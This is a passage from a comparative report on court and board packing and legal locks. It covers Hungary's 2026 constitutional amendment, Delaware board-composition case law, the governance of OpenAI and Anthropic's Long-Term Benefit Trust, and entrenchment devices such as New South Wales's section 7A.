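The Constitutional Court clearly meets the test of prior capture, since Fidesz had removed the opposition's veto over nominations and then filled the Court alone. The presidency doesn't meet it, because nobody had changed its rules to install Sulyok, and the case against him rests on his conduct, which a government can exaggerate much more easily than a change in the rules. The twelve-year limit on members of parliament is unrelated to capture.

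The remedy for the Court was limited and did not give Tisza control, since four new judges, or five by Fidesz's count, are well short of the eight needed for a majority of fifteen. The clause on the president was also narrow. The twelve-year limit, however, undermines the package. The government had not announced it before the draft appeared, and it was not urgent because it would have no effect until the next election. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) call it the most problematic provision. All three work for the Helsinki Committee and accept that removing Sulyok could be justified, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan.

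The amendment is weakest on selection. It improved some rules by letting constitutional judges choose their own president again and having judges propose up to three candidates for each of two posts, head of the Kúria and head of the national court office. But it gave the opposition no meaningful role in choosing constitutional judges. Tisza kept the power to fill the vacant seats alone, as Fidesz had, whereas Israel's repeal bill would at least restore the selection rules that the previous government replaced.

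The new procedure for removing the heads of the courts has a different weakness. Fazekas and colleagues expected it to require the support of two thirds of the judges who vote, so the Kúria's president would stay in office even if 60% voted against him. They would have preferred a single constitutional clause ending his term once parliament had elected a successor, because Fidesz had written special legislation to make him eligible for the post.

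Nobody outside Tisza had to agree to the amendment. Tisza told voters in its manifesto that Sulyok would go, but a general election is a crude way to approve one clause, and 46% of voters chose other parties. The obvious objection to requiring consent is that it would have let Fidesz veto the repair of its own work. One answer is to require consent for choosing new members but not for removing old ones. Tisza could have used its majority to empty the seats and given the opposition a real say in filling them, with a way to break deadlocks if the opposition refused to cooperate.

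Without such a rule, the amendment is easy to repeat. The election system could give Fidesz or another party two thirds of the seats in parliament with little more than half the vote, and that party could end Baka's term with a one-sentence amendment and cite Sulyok's removal as its precedent. The government has promised a new constitution after broad consultation and a referendum. Baka told parliament on the day he was elected that a constitution written only for the current majority would repeat the mistake Hungary was trying to overcome.

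## Company boards: Delaware's limits and the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic

Since 2013 no Hungarian court has been able to review parliament's reasons for changing a public body by constitutional amendment. Directors of a company incorporated in the US state of Delaware have less freedom. If they add seats to their own board during a contested election, a judge can review their reasons, sometimes within weeks, and cancel the new seats if those reasons are inadequate. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, as are most of the largest US corporations.

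### Charter and bylaws

Delaware's corporation statute lets a company fix the number of directors in its charter or leave it to the bylaws. As with staggered terms, directors and shareholders must agree to change a provision in the charter, but either group can change one in the bylaws without the other. If the bylaws set the number, directors can usually enlarge the board in a single meeting, and they normally fill the new seats themselves.

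Staggered terms are harder for directors to introduce. Delaware has allowed them since 1899, according to the state Supreme Court's ruling in *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc* (Ridgely, 2010). But a company can adopt them only in its charter, an initial bylaw or a bylaw that shareholders pass, so sitting directors can't vote themselves longer terms on their own.

A charter may also require a supermajority for particular changes, and under the statute shareholders need the same supermajority to repeal that requirement. Courts may strike down a similar requirement that directors add to the bylaws. In *Chesapeake v. Shore* (2000), the Delaware courts rejected a bylaw that raised the vote shareholders needed to amend the bylaws, because the directors had adopted it mainly to make themselves harder to unseat.

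The *Chesapeake* directors had the legal power to pass their bylaw, but they lost because Delaware judges also consider whether directors acted fairly. This test goes back to a 1971 dispute at Chris-Craft Industries. That October, a group of shareholders told the federal securities regulator they would try to vote out the company's management. Two days later, the directors moved the annual meeting forward from January 11 to December 8, which left the group little time to campaign. A new state law allowed directors to do this. Herrmann (1971), in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc*, restored the January date, writing that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". *Coster v. UIP* (2024), an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review's online edition, describes this as a rule that directors' actions are "twice-tested", for legal authority and then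 for equity.

### Blasius and the two extra directors

*Schnell* was an easy case in one respect, because the directors wanted to keep their jobs. In *Blasius Industries, Inc. v. Atlas Corporation*, Allen (1988) had to decide what happens when directors change the size of a board for honest reasons. William Allen was the chancellor, or head, of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court.

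Blasius Industries bought 9.1% of Atlas, a mining company, in 1987. It wanted Atlas to borrow heavily, sell assets and pay its shareholders $35 million in cash and $125 million in bonds. Atlas's management disliked the idea. Because Atlas's directors had staggered terms, Blasius could not replace a majority of them at once. It decided to pack the board instead. On December 30 it asked the other shareholders to raise the number of seats from seven to fifteen and elect eight new directors, who would outvote the seven already there.

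The directors responded the next day in an emergency telephone meeting, where they amended the bylaws to create two new seats and appointed two people of their own choice. This kept Blasius from gaining a majority because the charter, which Blasius could not amend without the board, capped the board at fifteen directors. With nine seats taken, Blasius could fill at most six, so its directors would be outnumbered nine to six.

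Atlas argued that it had planned to strengthen its board before Blasius appeared. This was partly true, since the chief executive had first approached one of the two new directors, an expert in mining economics, in 1986. But the approach led to nothing until Blasius applied pressure. A regular board meeting was only a week away, and Allen found that the company's lawyer wanted to act sooner because he feared that a court would forbid any enlargement. The chief executive also testified that they had discussed adding one, two or eight directors, which suggests that they were working out how many it would take to defeat a shareholder vote rather than looking for expertise.

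Allen nevertheless found that the directors had acted in good faith. They believed that Blasius's plan would do great harm, and he was inclined to agree that it was unsound. (Atlas's bankers later advised that it could bankrupt the company.) He also thought the two new directors were sensible choices, but he still cancelled their appointments.

Courts usually leave business decisions to honest and careful directors, Allen reasoned, because shareholders have hired them to make such decisions. Board membership is different because directors are the shareholders' agents, and their authority over other people's property comes from the shareholders' vote. If directors could block a vote whenever they honestly thought the shareholders were about to make a mistake, the shareholders could no longer replace them. Corporate law, he wrote, "does not create Platonic masters". The Atlas directors could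 spend the company's money on persuading shareholders that Blasius was wrong, but they could not make the vote pointless.

Allen did not ban such moves outright, because he could imagine an emergency that might excuse one. He required directors who act mainly to obstruct a shareholder vote to show a "compelling justification". Atlas's board had none, since it faced a shareholder with 9% of the stock and had plenty of time to make its case to shareholders.

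Blasius still lost the vote. Each of its proposals needed 1,486,293 shares and fell about 45,000 short, or 1.5% of the total. The directors had persuaded just enough shareholders, so they had not needed the two extra seats.

The rule in Blasius v. Atlas protects whoever elects the board against the directors on it, but it does not prohibit packing in general. The court cancelled the two seats that Atlas's directors had added, yet Allen held that shareholders were entitled to create the eight new seats Blasius wanted for the same purpose. Directors who want to stop shareholders from packing the board must rely on the charter, and Atlas's charter allowed fifteen seats when only seven were in use, leaving room for all eight.

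### Liquid Audio and Airgas

Holland (2003), in *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc.*, extended the principle to a board that was not about to lose its majority. Liquid Audio, which sold software for distributing music online, had five directors with staggered terms. Two seats came up for election in September 2002, and by mid-August it was clear that an investor group called MM would win both. The directors then expanded the board to seven and filled the new seats.

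If the board had stayed at five members, MM's nominees would have held only two votes. But the incumbents feared that some of their colleagues would resign rather than work with those nominees. One resignation would have produced a two-to-two tie, and two would have given MM a two-to-one majority. On the board of seven, MM's nominees faced five incumbents, so a tie would have required three resignations.

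The Court of Chancery upheld the enlargement because shareholders still had the same candidates to choose from, but the Supreme Court reversed. Holland reasoned that a vote can lose much of its effect even when the winners take their seats, so a challenger doesn't have to show that the directors prevented a change of control. The election result supports his reasoning, since shareholders gave MM its two seats but rejected its separate plan to add four more directors, which would have given it a majority. They apparently wanted MM to have influence without control, and the incumbents had reduced that influence before anyone voted.

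Shrinking a board can have the same effect. In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), directors facing a contested election cut the number of seats being filled from three to one, and said a smaller board would be cheaper and more efficient. The Court of Chancery blocked the cut because it guaranteed that the directors would keep control.

In *Airgas*, the bidder tried to get around the composition rule. Air Products was offering $5.5 billion for Airgas, an industrial gas company whose nine directors served staggered terms. Air Products won three seats at the annual meeting on September 15, 2010, and could not win three more until the next one. So it proposed a bylaw that moved the next meeting to January, four months later. The bylaw cut eight months from the remaining directors' terms without removing anyone.

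The bylaw passed with 51.8% of the votes cast, or 45.8% of the shares entitled to vote. Airgas's charter required 67% for any bylaw that conflicted with the staggered terms, so the result depended on whether this one did. The charter said that directors' terms expired at the annual meeting "held in the third year following the year of their election", but not that directors served three years. A meeting in January 2011 would be in the third year after 2008. The Court of Chancery thought the wording ambiguous and chose the reading that favored the shareholders' vote.

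The Supreme Court agreed that the wording was ambiguous but looked at how other companies understood it. Of the 89 Fortune 500 companies in Delaware with staggered boards, 58 used similar language, and 46 of those told their shareholders that directors served three-year terms. Air Products had told its own shareholders the same. The court held that the terms were three years and that the bylaw was invalid without a 67% vote. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery Opinion* (2010), a law firm's note on the case, also describes a second ground for the decision, that shortening the terms so much amounted to removing the directors, which also needed a 67% vote under the charter.

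Airgas won because the judges were willing to look beyond an unclear text, as Polish judges had been in 2007 when the constitution did not say who elected the judicial council's members. A drafter should not count on judges doing this. Ridgely points out that some companies write "three years" into the charter, which would have settled the dispute.

*Airgas* also contains a small example of packing. The chief executive, Peter McCausland, lost his seat in the September election. Eight days later, the directors created a tenth seat and gave it to him. The ruling mentions this only in a footnote, because nobody had asked the court to decide whether it was fair. The extra seat would not have stopped Air Products from winning a majority, since three more wins would have given it six of ten seats instead of six of nine.

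### The test since 2023

Allen's standard proved hard to use. Once a court demanded a compelling justification, the directors almost always lost, so judges who thought a board had behaved reasonably tended to find that obstructing the vote had not been its main purpose. Seitz (2023), in *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc*, replaced it with a single test for any board that interferes with an election or with a vote over control of the company. The directors have the burden of proof on both parts:

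- They must have faced a real threat to an important interest of the company, and their motives must have been proper. Believing that they know better than the shareholders does not count.
- Their response must have been reasonable and gone no further than necessary, and it must not have deprived shareholders of a vote or pushed them to vote a particular way.

Coster v. UIP shows that Delaware directors can now pass court review when they dilute a shareholder's vote. Marion Coster inherited half of UIP, a property services company in Washington. She and the other half-owner, Steven Schwat, could not agree on who should be on the board, so she asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian with broad powers. Many of UIP's contracts would have let its partners leave if the court appointed one. The directors, who included Schwat, sold a third of the company to a long-serving executive for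 $41,289.67. The sale cut Coster's share from a half to a third and ended the deadlock, which removed the reason for a custodian.

The Supreme Court upheld the sale. It accepted that the custodian threatened the company's survival and that the directors had long promised the executive shares. The lower court had called some of their other motives problematic, but found the good ones genuine. The threat makes the outcome defensible, but it is uncomfortable that the directors Coster was trying to replace permanently took away her power to block decisions. *Reviewing Board Action Interfering With Director Elections or Stockholder Voting Rights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) notes that even the lower court's "compelling justification" had mostly been a test of reasonableness and proportion. A board that adds seats just to survive an election should still lose in court,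 because it cannot argue that it knows better than the voters. But a board with a real emergency and mixed motives has a better chance than under Allen's wording.

In July 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the new test in *Kellner v. AIM ImmunoTech* and refused to enforce bylaws that a drug company's directors had adopted to obstruct a rival's nominations. Since August 2024 Delaware's statute has allowed a company to promise a shareholder by contract not to take certain actions without that shareholder's consent, which offers another way to protect a board's size. In March 2025 the legislature narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, which could make it harder for them to find out, before suing, what directors were thinking.

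### What public law often lacks

These cases moved much faster than most of those in Europe.

| Case | Change | Lawsuit filed | Ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Schnell* | Meeting brought forward by five weeks | November 1, 1971 | November 29, 1971 | Reversed |
| *Blasius* | Board raised from 7 to 9 | December 30, 1987 | July 25, 1988 | Reversed |
| *Liquid Audio* | Board raised from 5 to 7 | August 26, 2002 | January 7, 2003 | Reversed |
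| *Airgas* | Terms cut by eight months | Autumn 2010 | November 23, 2010 | Reversed |
| *Coster* | New shares issued | 2018 | June 28, 2023 | Upheld |

András Baka waited four and a half years for a judgment on his removal from Hungary's Supreme Court, and by then his term had run out. The Liquid Audio shareholders waited less than five months, including a trial and an appeal, and the court could still undo the change. (*Coster*, which went up to the Supreme Court twice, shows that Delaware can be slow too.)

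Delaware's judges also ask why a board's size was changed. North Carolina's courts ask how much control the governor still has over the elections board, so a legislature with bad motives could pass their test. When Utah's legislature added two justices after losing several major cases, the state constitution did not require it to show that the court needed them. Under the *Coster* test, the legislature would have had to name a real problem and explain why adding judges to the lower courts would not have been enough.

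Delaware's method would be difficult to apply to legislatures, though. A company board has a handful of members, and a court can question them all and read their messages. Atlas's chief executive had written in his diary that "we must dilute these people down". A legislature has hundreds of members who vote for different reasons, and lawmakers usually have legal protection against such questions. The method also depends on knowing who the owners are. Allen could side with the shareholders because directors have no authority except on their behalf. An elected parliament can itself claim to speak for the voters, and the court it is packing may be the one that would have to hear the case.

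### OpenAI: five days in November 2023

OpenAI's history shows how little composition rules matter when directors are under too much pressure to stay. In 2023 a nonprofit with no shareholders controlled the company, and the nonprofit's six directors chose their own colleagues and successors. On November 17, four of them, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company the same day.

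More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever signed their letter. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return as chief executive, with a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo remained. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new members.

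The change in OpenAI's board after it dismissed Altman was not packing by this report's definition, because nobody added a seat, shortened a term or rewrote the rule on who chose the directors. The majority nevertheless changed faster than in any of the public cases. The old directors had the legal right to stay, but they might then have been overseeing a company without staff. Even if someone had sued, a Delaware court would probably have had little to do, because the directors agreed to leave and there was no shareholder vote to protect. Whether the change was a capture or a correction depends on whether the board had good grounds to dismiss Altman, which people still dispute.

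### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025, and the business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft about 27%.

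The OpenAI Foundation has much more power over the company's board than its stake suggests. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The directors would gain almost nothing by packing the board, because the foundation could dismiss them. Investors can't pack the board unless they first get the foundation's special rights changed.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed the commitments on which she based her decision not to object:

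- The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee stays within the foundation and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, and may attend the company's board meetings.
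- Within a year, the foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on the company's board.
- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached his own agreement with the company.

The commitment on separate directors addresses the main weakness, the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the foundation's board except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so the power to dismiss the company's directors lay largely with those directors themselves. Two separate directors can ask awkward questions, but they cannot outvote the rest.

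The foundation's own board is also the easiest route to control of the company. Its members still choose their successors, as in 2023, so whoever gains a majority can replace the company's whole board without changing any of its rules. Shareholders don't elect the foundation's directors, so the attorneys general are the main outsiders who could object. Advance notice gives them time to negotiate or sue, but no veto. Their willingness to act may change with each election, since both states elect their attorneys general.

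### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave a separate body the power to elect and remove some of its directors, under an arrangement it described in September 2023. The five trustees of this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock that carries the power. The number of directors they could elect was to rise as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. By May 2025 the Trust had elected two directors, the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings.

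A right to elect a majority of the board is much safer than a right to elect a fixed number of directors. If the Trust could elect only three directors on a board of five, the company could add two seats and leave it with three of seven. With a right to elect a majority, the Trust can fill more seats as the board expands. *Coster* should also protect the Trust, because its power takes the form of stock. If Anthropic's other directors added seats to weaken the Trust's vote, the Trust could sue them as a shareholder and make them justify the change. OpenAI's nonprofit directors had no comparable protection in 2023.

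The trustees have less protection. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so a majority could change the Trust's membership quickly. Longer, staggered terms would make that harder, though they would also keep a bad trustee in place longer.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share rises as the Trust gains power over the board. Anthropic called this a failsafe and expected most amendments to come from an agreement between the trustees and either the directors or the shareholders. It explained that the design was an experiment that might need correcting, and that there would be less need for changes as the company gained experience.

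There is a good argument for some failsafe, because nobody outside the Trust elects the trustees, and someone would have to be able to step in if they behaved badly or stopped functioning. But Anthropic gave this power to the shareholders, and the Trust exists to keep the board from serving only their financial interests. A shareholder majority is most likely to want to use the failsafe when the Trust is costing it money.

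The Trust's security therefore depends on the percentage of votes needed to remove its power and on who holds those votes. Anthropic's 2023 description left out the percentage and did not say how the voting shares were divided among founders, employees and investors. If the threshold were 75%, holders of just over a quarter of the votes could block the change, and at 90% just over a tenth would be enough. Without both figures, an outsider can't tell whether the founders could defend the Trust alone, or whether a few large investors could abolish it. The *Coster* test would be of little help to the trustees against a shareholder vote to take away the Trust's power, because it protects shareholders' votes from interference by directors.

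## Legal locks on size and selection rules, compared across the cases

How secure Anthropic's Trust is depends on the vote needed for a change and who holds those votes. The same two facts explain most of the outcomes in public bodies.

| Case | Move | Where the rule was | Consent needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, 1937 | Add up to six seats | Statute | Both houses and the president | Failed: Senate Democrats refused |
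| US Maritime Commission, 1950 | Abolish and replace it | Statute, which a presidential plan could override | None, unless either house objected | Succeeded: neither house objected |
| North Carolina elections board, 2018 | Split it evenly between parties | State constitution, as courts read it | Legislature and voters | Failed: voters rejected it |
| North Carolina elections board, 2024 | Let the auditor appoint it | Statute | Legislature, with enough votes to override a veto | Succeeded so far: courts have let it stand |
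| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010–11 | Change the nominators, add four seats | Constitution | Two thirds of parliament | Succeeded: one alliance had two thirds |
| Hungary's central bank, 2011–12 | Merge it under a new president | Constitution and EU law | Two thirds of parliament, within EU limits | Withdrawn: the EU objected while Hungary wanted a loan |
| Poland's judicial council, 2017 | Let parliament elect 15 members | Statute, because the constitution named no electors | Both houses and the president | Succeeded: one party and its ally held all three |
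| Israel's selection committee, 2023 | Give the coalition a majority | Basic Law | Simple majority of the Knesset | Suspended: mass protests |
| Pakistan's Judicial Commission, 2024 | Add five political seats | Constitution | Two thirds of both houses | Succeeded: one Senate vote to spare |
| Hungary's Constitutional Court and presidency, 2026 | Retire four judges, end the president's term | Constitution | Two thirds of parliament | Succeeded: one party had two thirds |
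| Atlas (company), 1987 | Add two directors | Bylaws | Directors alone | Failed: a judge cancelled the seats |
| Airgas (company), 2010 | Shorten directors' terms | Charter | 67% of shares | Failed: 45.8% voted for it |

Six of these twelve attempts succeeded. In five of the six, the side that wanted the change had all the votes the procedure required, and in the sixth, Truman only needed Congress not to object. Whether a rule was set by a constitution or an ordinary statute mattered less than one might expect. Governments in Hungary and Pakistan rewrote their constitutions, while Roosevelt failed to change a rule set by ordinary statute.

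The failures have less in common. North Carolina's legislators and Airgas's bidder needed consent from people they did not control, and did not get enough of it. Atlas's directors needed nobody's consent, but a judge could review their reasons for acting. Roosevelt and Netanyahu are the exceptions, because their parties had enough seats and they faced no legal lock. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks how constitutional arrangements come to withstand opposition, and in these two cases they did so for political reasons.

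The table probably understates the effect of legal locks, since it leaves out changes that nobody attempted because they looked too difficult. For example, American reformers propose adding justices rather than shortening their terms partly because the Constitution protects the justices' tenure.

### Hungary's four-fifths rule

In the 1990s a coalition of Socialists and liberals held two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to write a new constitution alone. Instead, it amended the old one to require four fifths of members to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution.

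On July 5, 2010, Orbán's alliance repealed the four-fifths rule with an ordinary constitutional amendment, which required two thirds of the 386 members, or 258 votes. The alliance had won 263 seats that year, 46 short of the 309 needed for four fifths. Kovács and Tóth cite the scholar Andrew Arato's objection that a two-thirds majority cannot change what only a four-fifths majority can change.

Arato's principle is sensible, but the text did not contain it. The provision required a four-fifths vote for one step in drafting a constitution, but had no special protection against repeal. If repealing it had also required four fifths, the alliance would have had no lawful way around the rule.

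### The referendum in New South Wales

The Australian colony of New South Wales lost its first constitutional locks in the same way. Its 1855 constitution required a two-thirds vote in both houses to make the appointed upper house, the Legislative Council, elected. An ordinary majority repealed this requirement two years later (Loveland 2023, *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle For Constitutional Amendment*). Neighboring Queensland copied the rules and repealed them, also by ordinary majority, in 1871 and 1908.

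In the 1920s the Labor Party in the Australian state of New South Wales wanted to abolish the state's Legislative Council. The governor appointed the Council's members for life, and no law limited their number. In 1926 Premier Jack Lang persuaded the governor to appoint enough Labor members to pass an abolition bill, but several Labor members deserted and the bill failed. Lang then lost an election to the conservative Thomas Bavin, who expected him to return and try again.

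In 1929 Bavin's government added section 7A to the state constitution. After both houses passed a bill to abolish the Council or alter its powers, voters had to approve it in a referendum held at least two months later. The drafters avoided the mistake of 1855 by requiring, in subsection 6, a referendum on any bill to repeal section 7A itself.

Few people expected this to work. Bavin's attorney general told parliament that a later parliament could repeal section 7A, and Lang called the bill "so much waste paper". After Labor won 55 of the 90 seats in the lower house in 1930, both houses passed two bills, one to repeal the section and one to abolish the Council. The opposition let them through the Council so that the courts could decide.

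Arthur Trethowan and other members of the Council sued to stop the government from presenting the bills for royal assent. They won by four judges to one in the state's Supreme Court and by three to two in the High Court of Australia in March 1931. The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Australia, agreed in 1932.

The decision depended on a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865. It gave each colonial legislature full power to make laws about its own constitution, provided it passed them in the "manner and form" that existing law required. The two dissenting judges in the High Court did not think "manner and form" could include a referendum, because voters can't debate or amend a bill as a legislature can. The Privy Council held in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) that the words were wide enough to include one. Section 7A was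 existing law, so a repeal without a referendum would have been void.

Self-entrenchment was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Without subsection 6, Lang could have repealed the section first and then abolished the Council. Without the British statute, the judges might have treated the 1929 law as an ordinary act that a later one could replace. It also helped that the courts stopped the bills before the Council had disappeared. Unlike Israel's justices, the judges did not have their own seats at stake. Australian courts still enforce such rules. *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet* (Johnston, 2017) discusses a High Court ruling that upheld a rule requiring absolute majorities in both houses to change Western Australia's electoral distribution.

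A good objection to Bavin's method is that a bare majority in parliament imposed a referendum requirement on its successors without holding a referendum itself. Labor raised this objection at the time, and Bavin answered that voters had approved the idea when they elected him. Loveland suspects he avoided a referendum because he expected to lose it.

### Queensland's upper house

Queensland also had a Legislative Council of life members with no fixed number of seats, and Labor governments that wanted to abolish it. A 1908 law let the government put a bill to a referendum if the Council had rejected it twice. Labor used this law to put abolition to the voters in May 1917, and 61% voted against it.

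The 1908 law allowed a referendum to bypass the Council but did not require one. In January 1920 Premier Edward Theodore persuaded the departing governor to leave a Labor politician, William Lennon, as acting governor. Lennon promptly appointed 14 Labor members to the Council, whom newspapers called the "Suicide Squad". In October 1921 they voted to abolish the Council. The measure needed British assent, but Winston Churchill, the colonial secretary, considered it a matter for Queensland, and it became law in 1922.

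Theodore had campaigned on abolition in the 1920 election, and his party gained seats at the next one, so abolition had some electoral support. But he achieved it by making 14 appointments, after 61% of voters had rejected it in 1917. In 1921 his government also set a retirement age of 70 for Supreme Court judges, which removed several who had ruled against it.

In New South Wales, section 7A made packing the Council useless as a way to abolish it, because the new members would still have needed the voters' agreement. The section did not limit how many members a governor could appoint.

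### Binding the next legislature

Most legislatures cannot make a lock like section 7A by themselves. When two statutes conflict, courts normally apply the later one, because each elected legislature has the same authority as the last. Otherwise a party about to lose an election could stop the winners from repealing any of its program. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), the US Supreme Court held that an Ohio statute that "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat did not bind later legislatures.

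*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule 2002) argues that American law should drop this principle. Posner and Vermeule find nothing in the US Constitution that forbids one Congress to bind another. They also note that Congress already shapes future law through sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date even if a later majority would have left it alone. Binding promises can also be useful, since lenders may charge a government less if its successors can't repudiate the debt by a simple majority.

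One logical objection to legal locks is that a majority can repeal the lock first. If a law bans bicycles from a park and requires two thirds to lift the ban, a later majority could repeal the two-thirds clause and then the ban. A second clause protecting the first would need a third to protect it, and so on forever. One proposed solution is a single clause that requires two thirds to repeal either the ban or the clause itself. Subsection 6 in New South Wales protected itself in the same way.

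In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) reply that the framers of the Constitution accepted the traditional ban on binding successors. They argue that if a bare majority could entrench a statute, Congress could in effect amend the Constitution by majority vote. They would presume a lock undesirable unless it passed by the same supermajority it requires for repeal. In *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, Doran (2018) surveys other critics, who make more practical points. Julian Eule wrote that later legislators know more about what society needs, and John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky feared that entrenchment would prolong the influence of "temporary radical majorities".

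Doran finds neither side's constitutional arguments convincing. The critics appeal to the equal authority of every Congress, which he considers circular, because complete authority could mean either that an earlier Congress may bind a later one or that the later one may ignore the earlier. Posner and Vermeule argue that Congress may bind its successors because the Constitution doesn't forbid it. Doran calls this weak, because the Constitution gives Congress only the powers it lists. He thinks the question hardly matters, because each house of Congress judges its own procedure. If a later Congress passes a bill by simple majority despite an old two-thirds clause, and treats it as law, nobody can overrule that decision. In 2011 Congress set ten years of spending caps without trying to bind later Congresses to them, and it relaxed them in 2013, 2015 and 2018.

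Posner and Vermeule would answer that a law can be binding even if no court enforces it, and they take no position on whether courts should enforce it. Their view is reasonable, but it offers little help to a commissioner who has just lost a seat. In the United States, a composition rule that must survive a hostile Congress has to be in the Constitution or another law that Congress cannot change alone.

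Rappaport and McGinnis's test is a good test of fairness. Bavin's law fails it because he did not hold the referendum that he required of his successors. But passing the test does not prove broad agreement where one party can reach the supermajority alone. Orbán's alliance adopted its constitutional changes by the same two-thirds majority needed to reverse them.

### What each device stops

A number written into a constitution stops a government from adding or cutting seats by ordinary law. Germany adopted one for its Federal Constitutional Court. ConstitutionNet's *Resilience lite* explains that under the old law, a simple majority in parliament could have changed the court's main structural features. According to DW, the amendment fixes the number of judges at 16 and their terms at 12 years, and covers their maximum age. Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional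 Court* reports that 600 of the 733 members of the lower house voted for it on December 19, 2024. The upper house, which represents the states, approved it by the required two thirds the next day.

Germany's government and main opposition drafted the change together, while the Keep Nine amendment in the United States won only one vote from the other party. A fixed number of judges is easier to agree on when neither side expects to lose from it. But it neither obliges anyone to fill a vacancy nor determines who chooses the judges.

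Self-entrenchment blocks the two-step route that Hungary's alliance used in 2010. It doesn't stop a party that can meet the harder test, and it may not stop one that renames the protected body. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that can't lift its ban on bicycles in a park, so it closes the park and reopens it as a "recreational area". Hungary did something similar when it renamed its Supreme Court and ended András Baka's term as the court's president. Posner and Vermeule think judges can see through such tricks, as they do in tax cases. A drafter can make that easier by protecting whatever body performs certain functions, regardless of its name.

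Protecting sitting members stops a government from freeing seats early through abolition, mergers or sudden changes to the retirement age. It does not stop a government from adding seats, as Hungary did when it added four judges without displacing anyone. Protected mandates therefore work best alongside a fixed number of seats. With both in place, a government has to wait for ordinary vacancies, though neither rule determines who fills them.

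A requirement of cross-party consent can stop even a party with two thirds of parliament from filling a board alone, as Hungary's old nominating committee did for twenty years. The drawback is deadlock, or deals in which each side accepts the other's loyalists. The rule also needs a careful definition of a party. Hungary's committee gave one seat to each parliamentary group, and Orbán's alliance sat as two groups, although it had run on a joint list. If groups have equal votes, a large party can gain votes by splitting.

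Referendums are harder for a governing party to control than parliamentary votes, because people who support a party may still reject one of its proposals. Queensland's voters refused to abolish the state's Legislative Council in 1917, two years after they had elected a Labor government. Voters in New South Wales also refused to abolish their Council in 1961, and soon afterwards gave Labor a larger majority. North Carolina's voters refused to split the elections board in 2018. Hungary's constitution required no referendum, so an alliance with 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats never had to ask voters about the Constitutional Court separately. But a referendum requirement covers only the changes it lists, and the ballot wording can mislead. The Queensland ballot offered a vote "for" a bill "abolishing the Legislative Council", and Premier Tom Ryan's biographer suspected that some people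 who meant to support abolition voted against it.

Postponing a change until after the next election removes much of the temptation to seize seats at once, though it doesn't deter a party that expects to keep winning. A delay would have weakened North Carolina's lame-duck law of December 2016. It also gives the election's winners a chance to repeal the change before anyone uses it. As with Israel's law of 2025, a delay can lead to a fairer design, but it can also encourage politicians to leave seats empty until the new rules apply.

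Treaty obligations can bind a government that can rewrite its own constitution, which no purely domestic lock can do if one party meets every threshold. EU law helped Hungary's central bank governor finish his term and gave Polish judges an authority to cite against their country's Constitutional Tribunal. It did not return Hungary's data-protection commissioner to office, and it did not cover the country's Fiscal Council. An outside authority may also choose not to intervene, as Churchill did in Queensland. All these legal locks need someone willing to enforce them, unlike technical locks, which would build the restriction into the equipment.

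### The case against locks

A lock protects whoever holds the seats when it takes effect, including people who got them unfairly. Hungary's new government could replace Orbán's appointees in 2026 because it had won two thirds of the seats in parliament. With 60%, it would have had a clear mandate but almost no way to remove the appointees. Before the election, Bakó asked in *Governing Without Being in Power* whether such a government should dismiss the old officials or cooperate with them.

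Thresholds can also restrain the wrong governments. Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) notes that Hungary's 2026 election was the fifth in a row to give one party two thirds of the seats, and calls for abolishing the country's "cardinal laws", which need a two-thirds vote. These laws have not forced a government to negotiate, except between 2015 and 2018, when Fidesz was just short of two thirds. They would restrain a weaker government, which is less dangerous. The criticism is strong for Hungary, where the election system turns about half the vote into two thirds of the seats, but weaker for Germany, where no single party comes close to two thirds.

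Locks can also protect bodies that should change. The Australian upper houses consisted of life members who regularly blocked elected governments. Congress had good reasons to break up the Atomic Energy Commission, which was promoting the industry it regulated, and a constitutional lock might have preserved it. Hard locks also tend to limit reform to small steps, because the last votes needed to pass it come from people who are fairly content with the existing rule.

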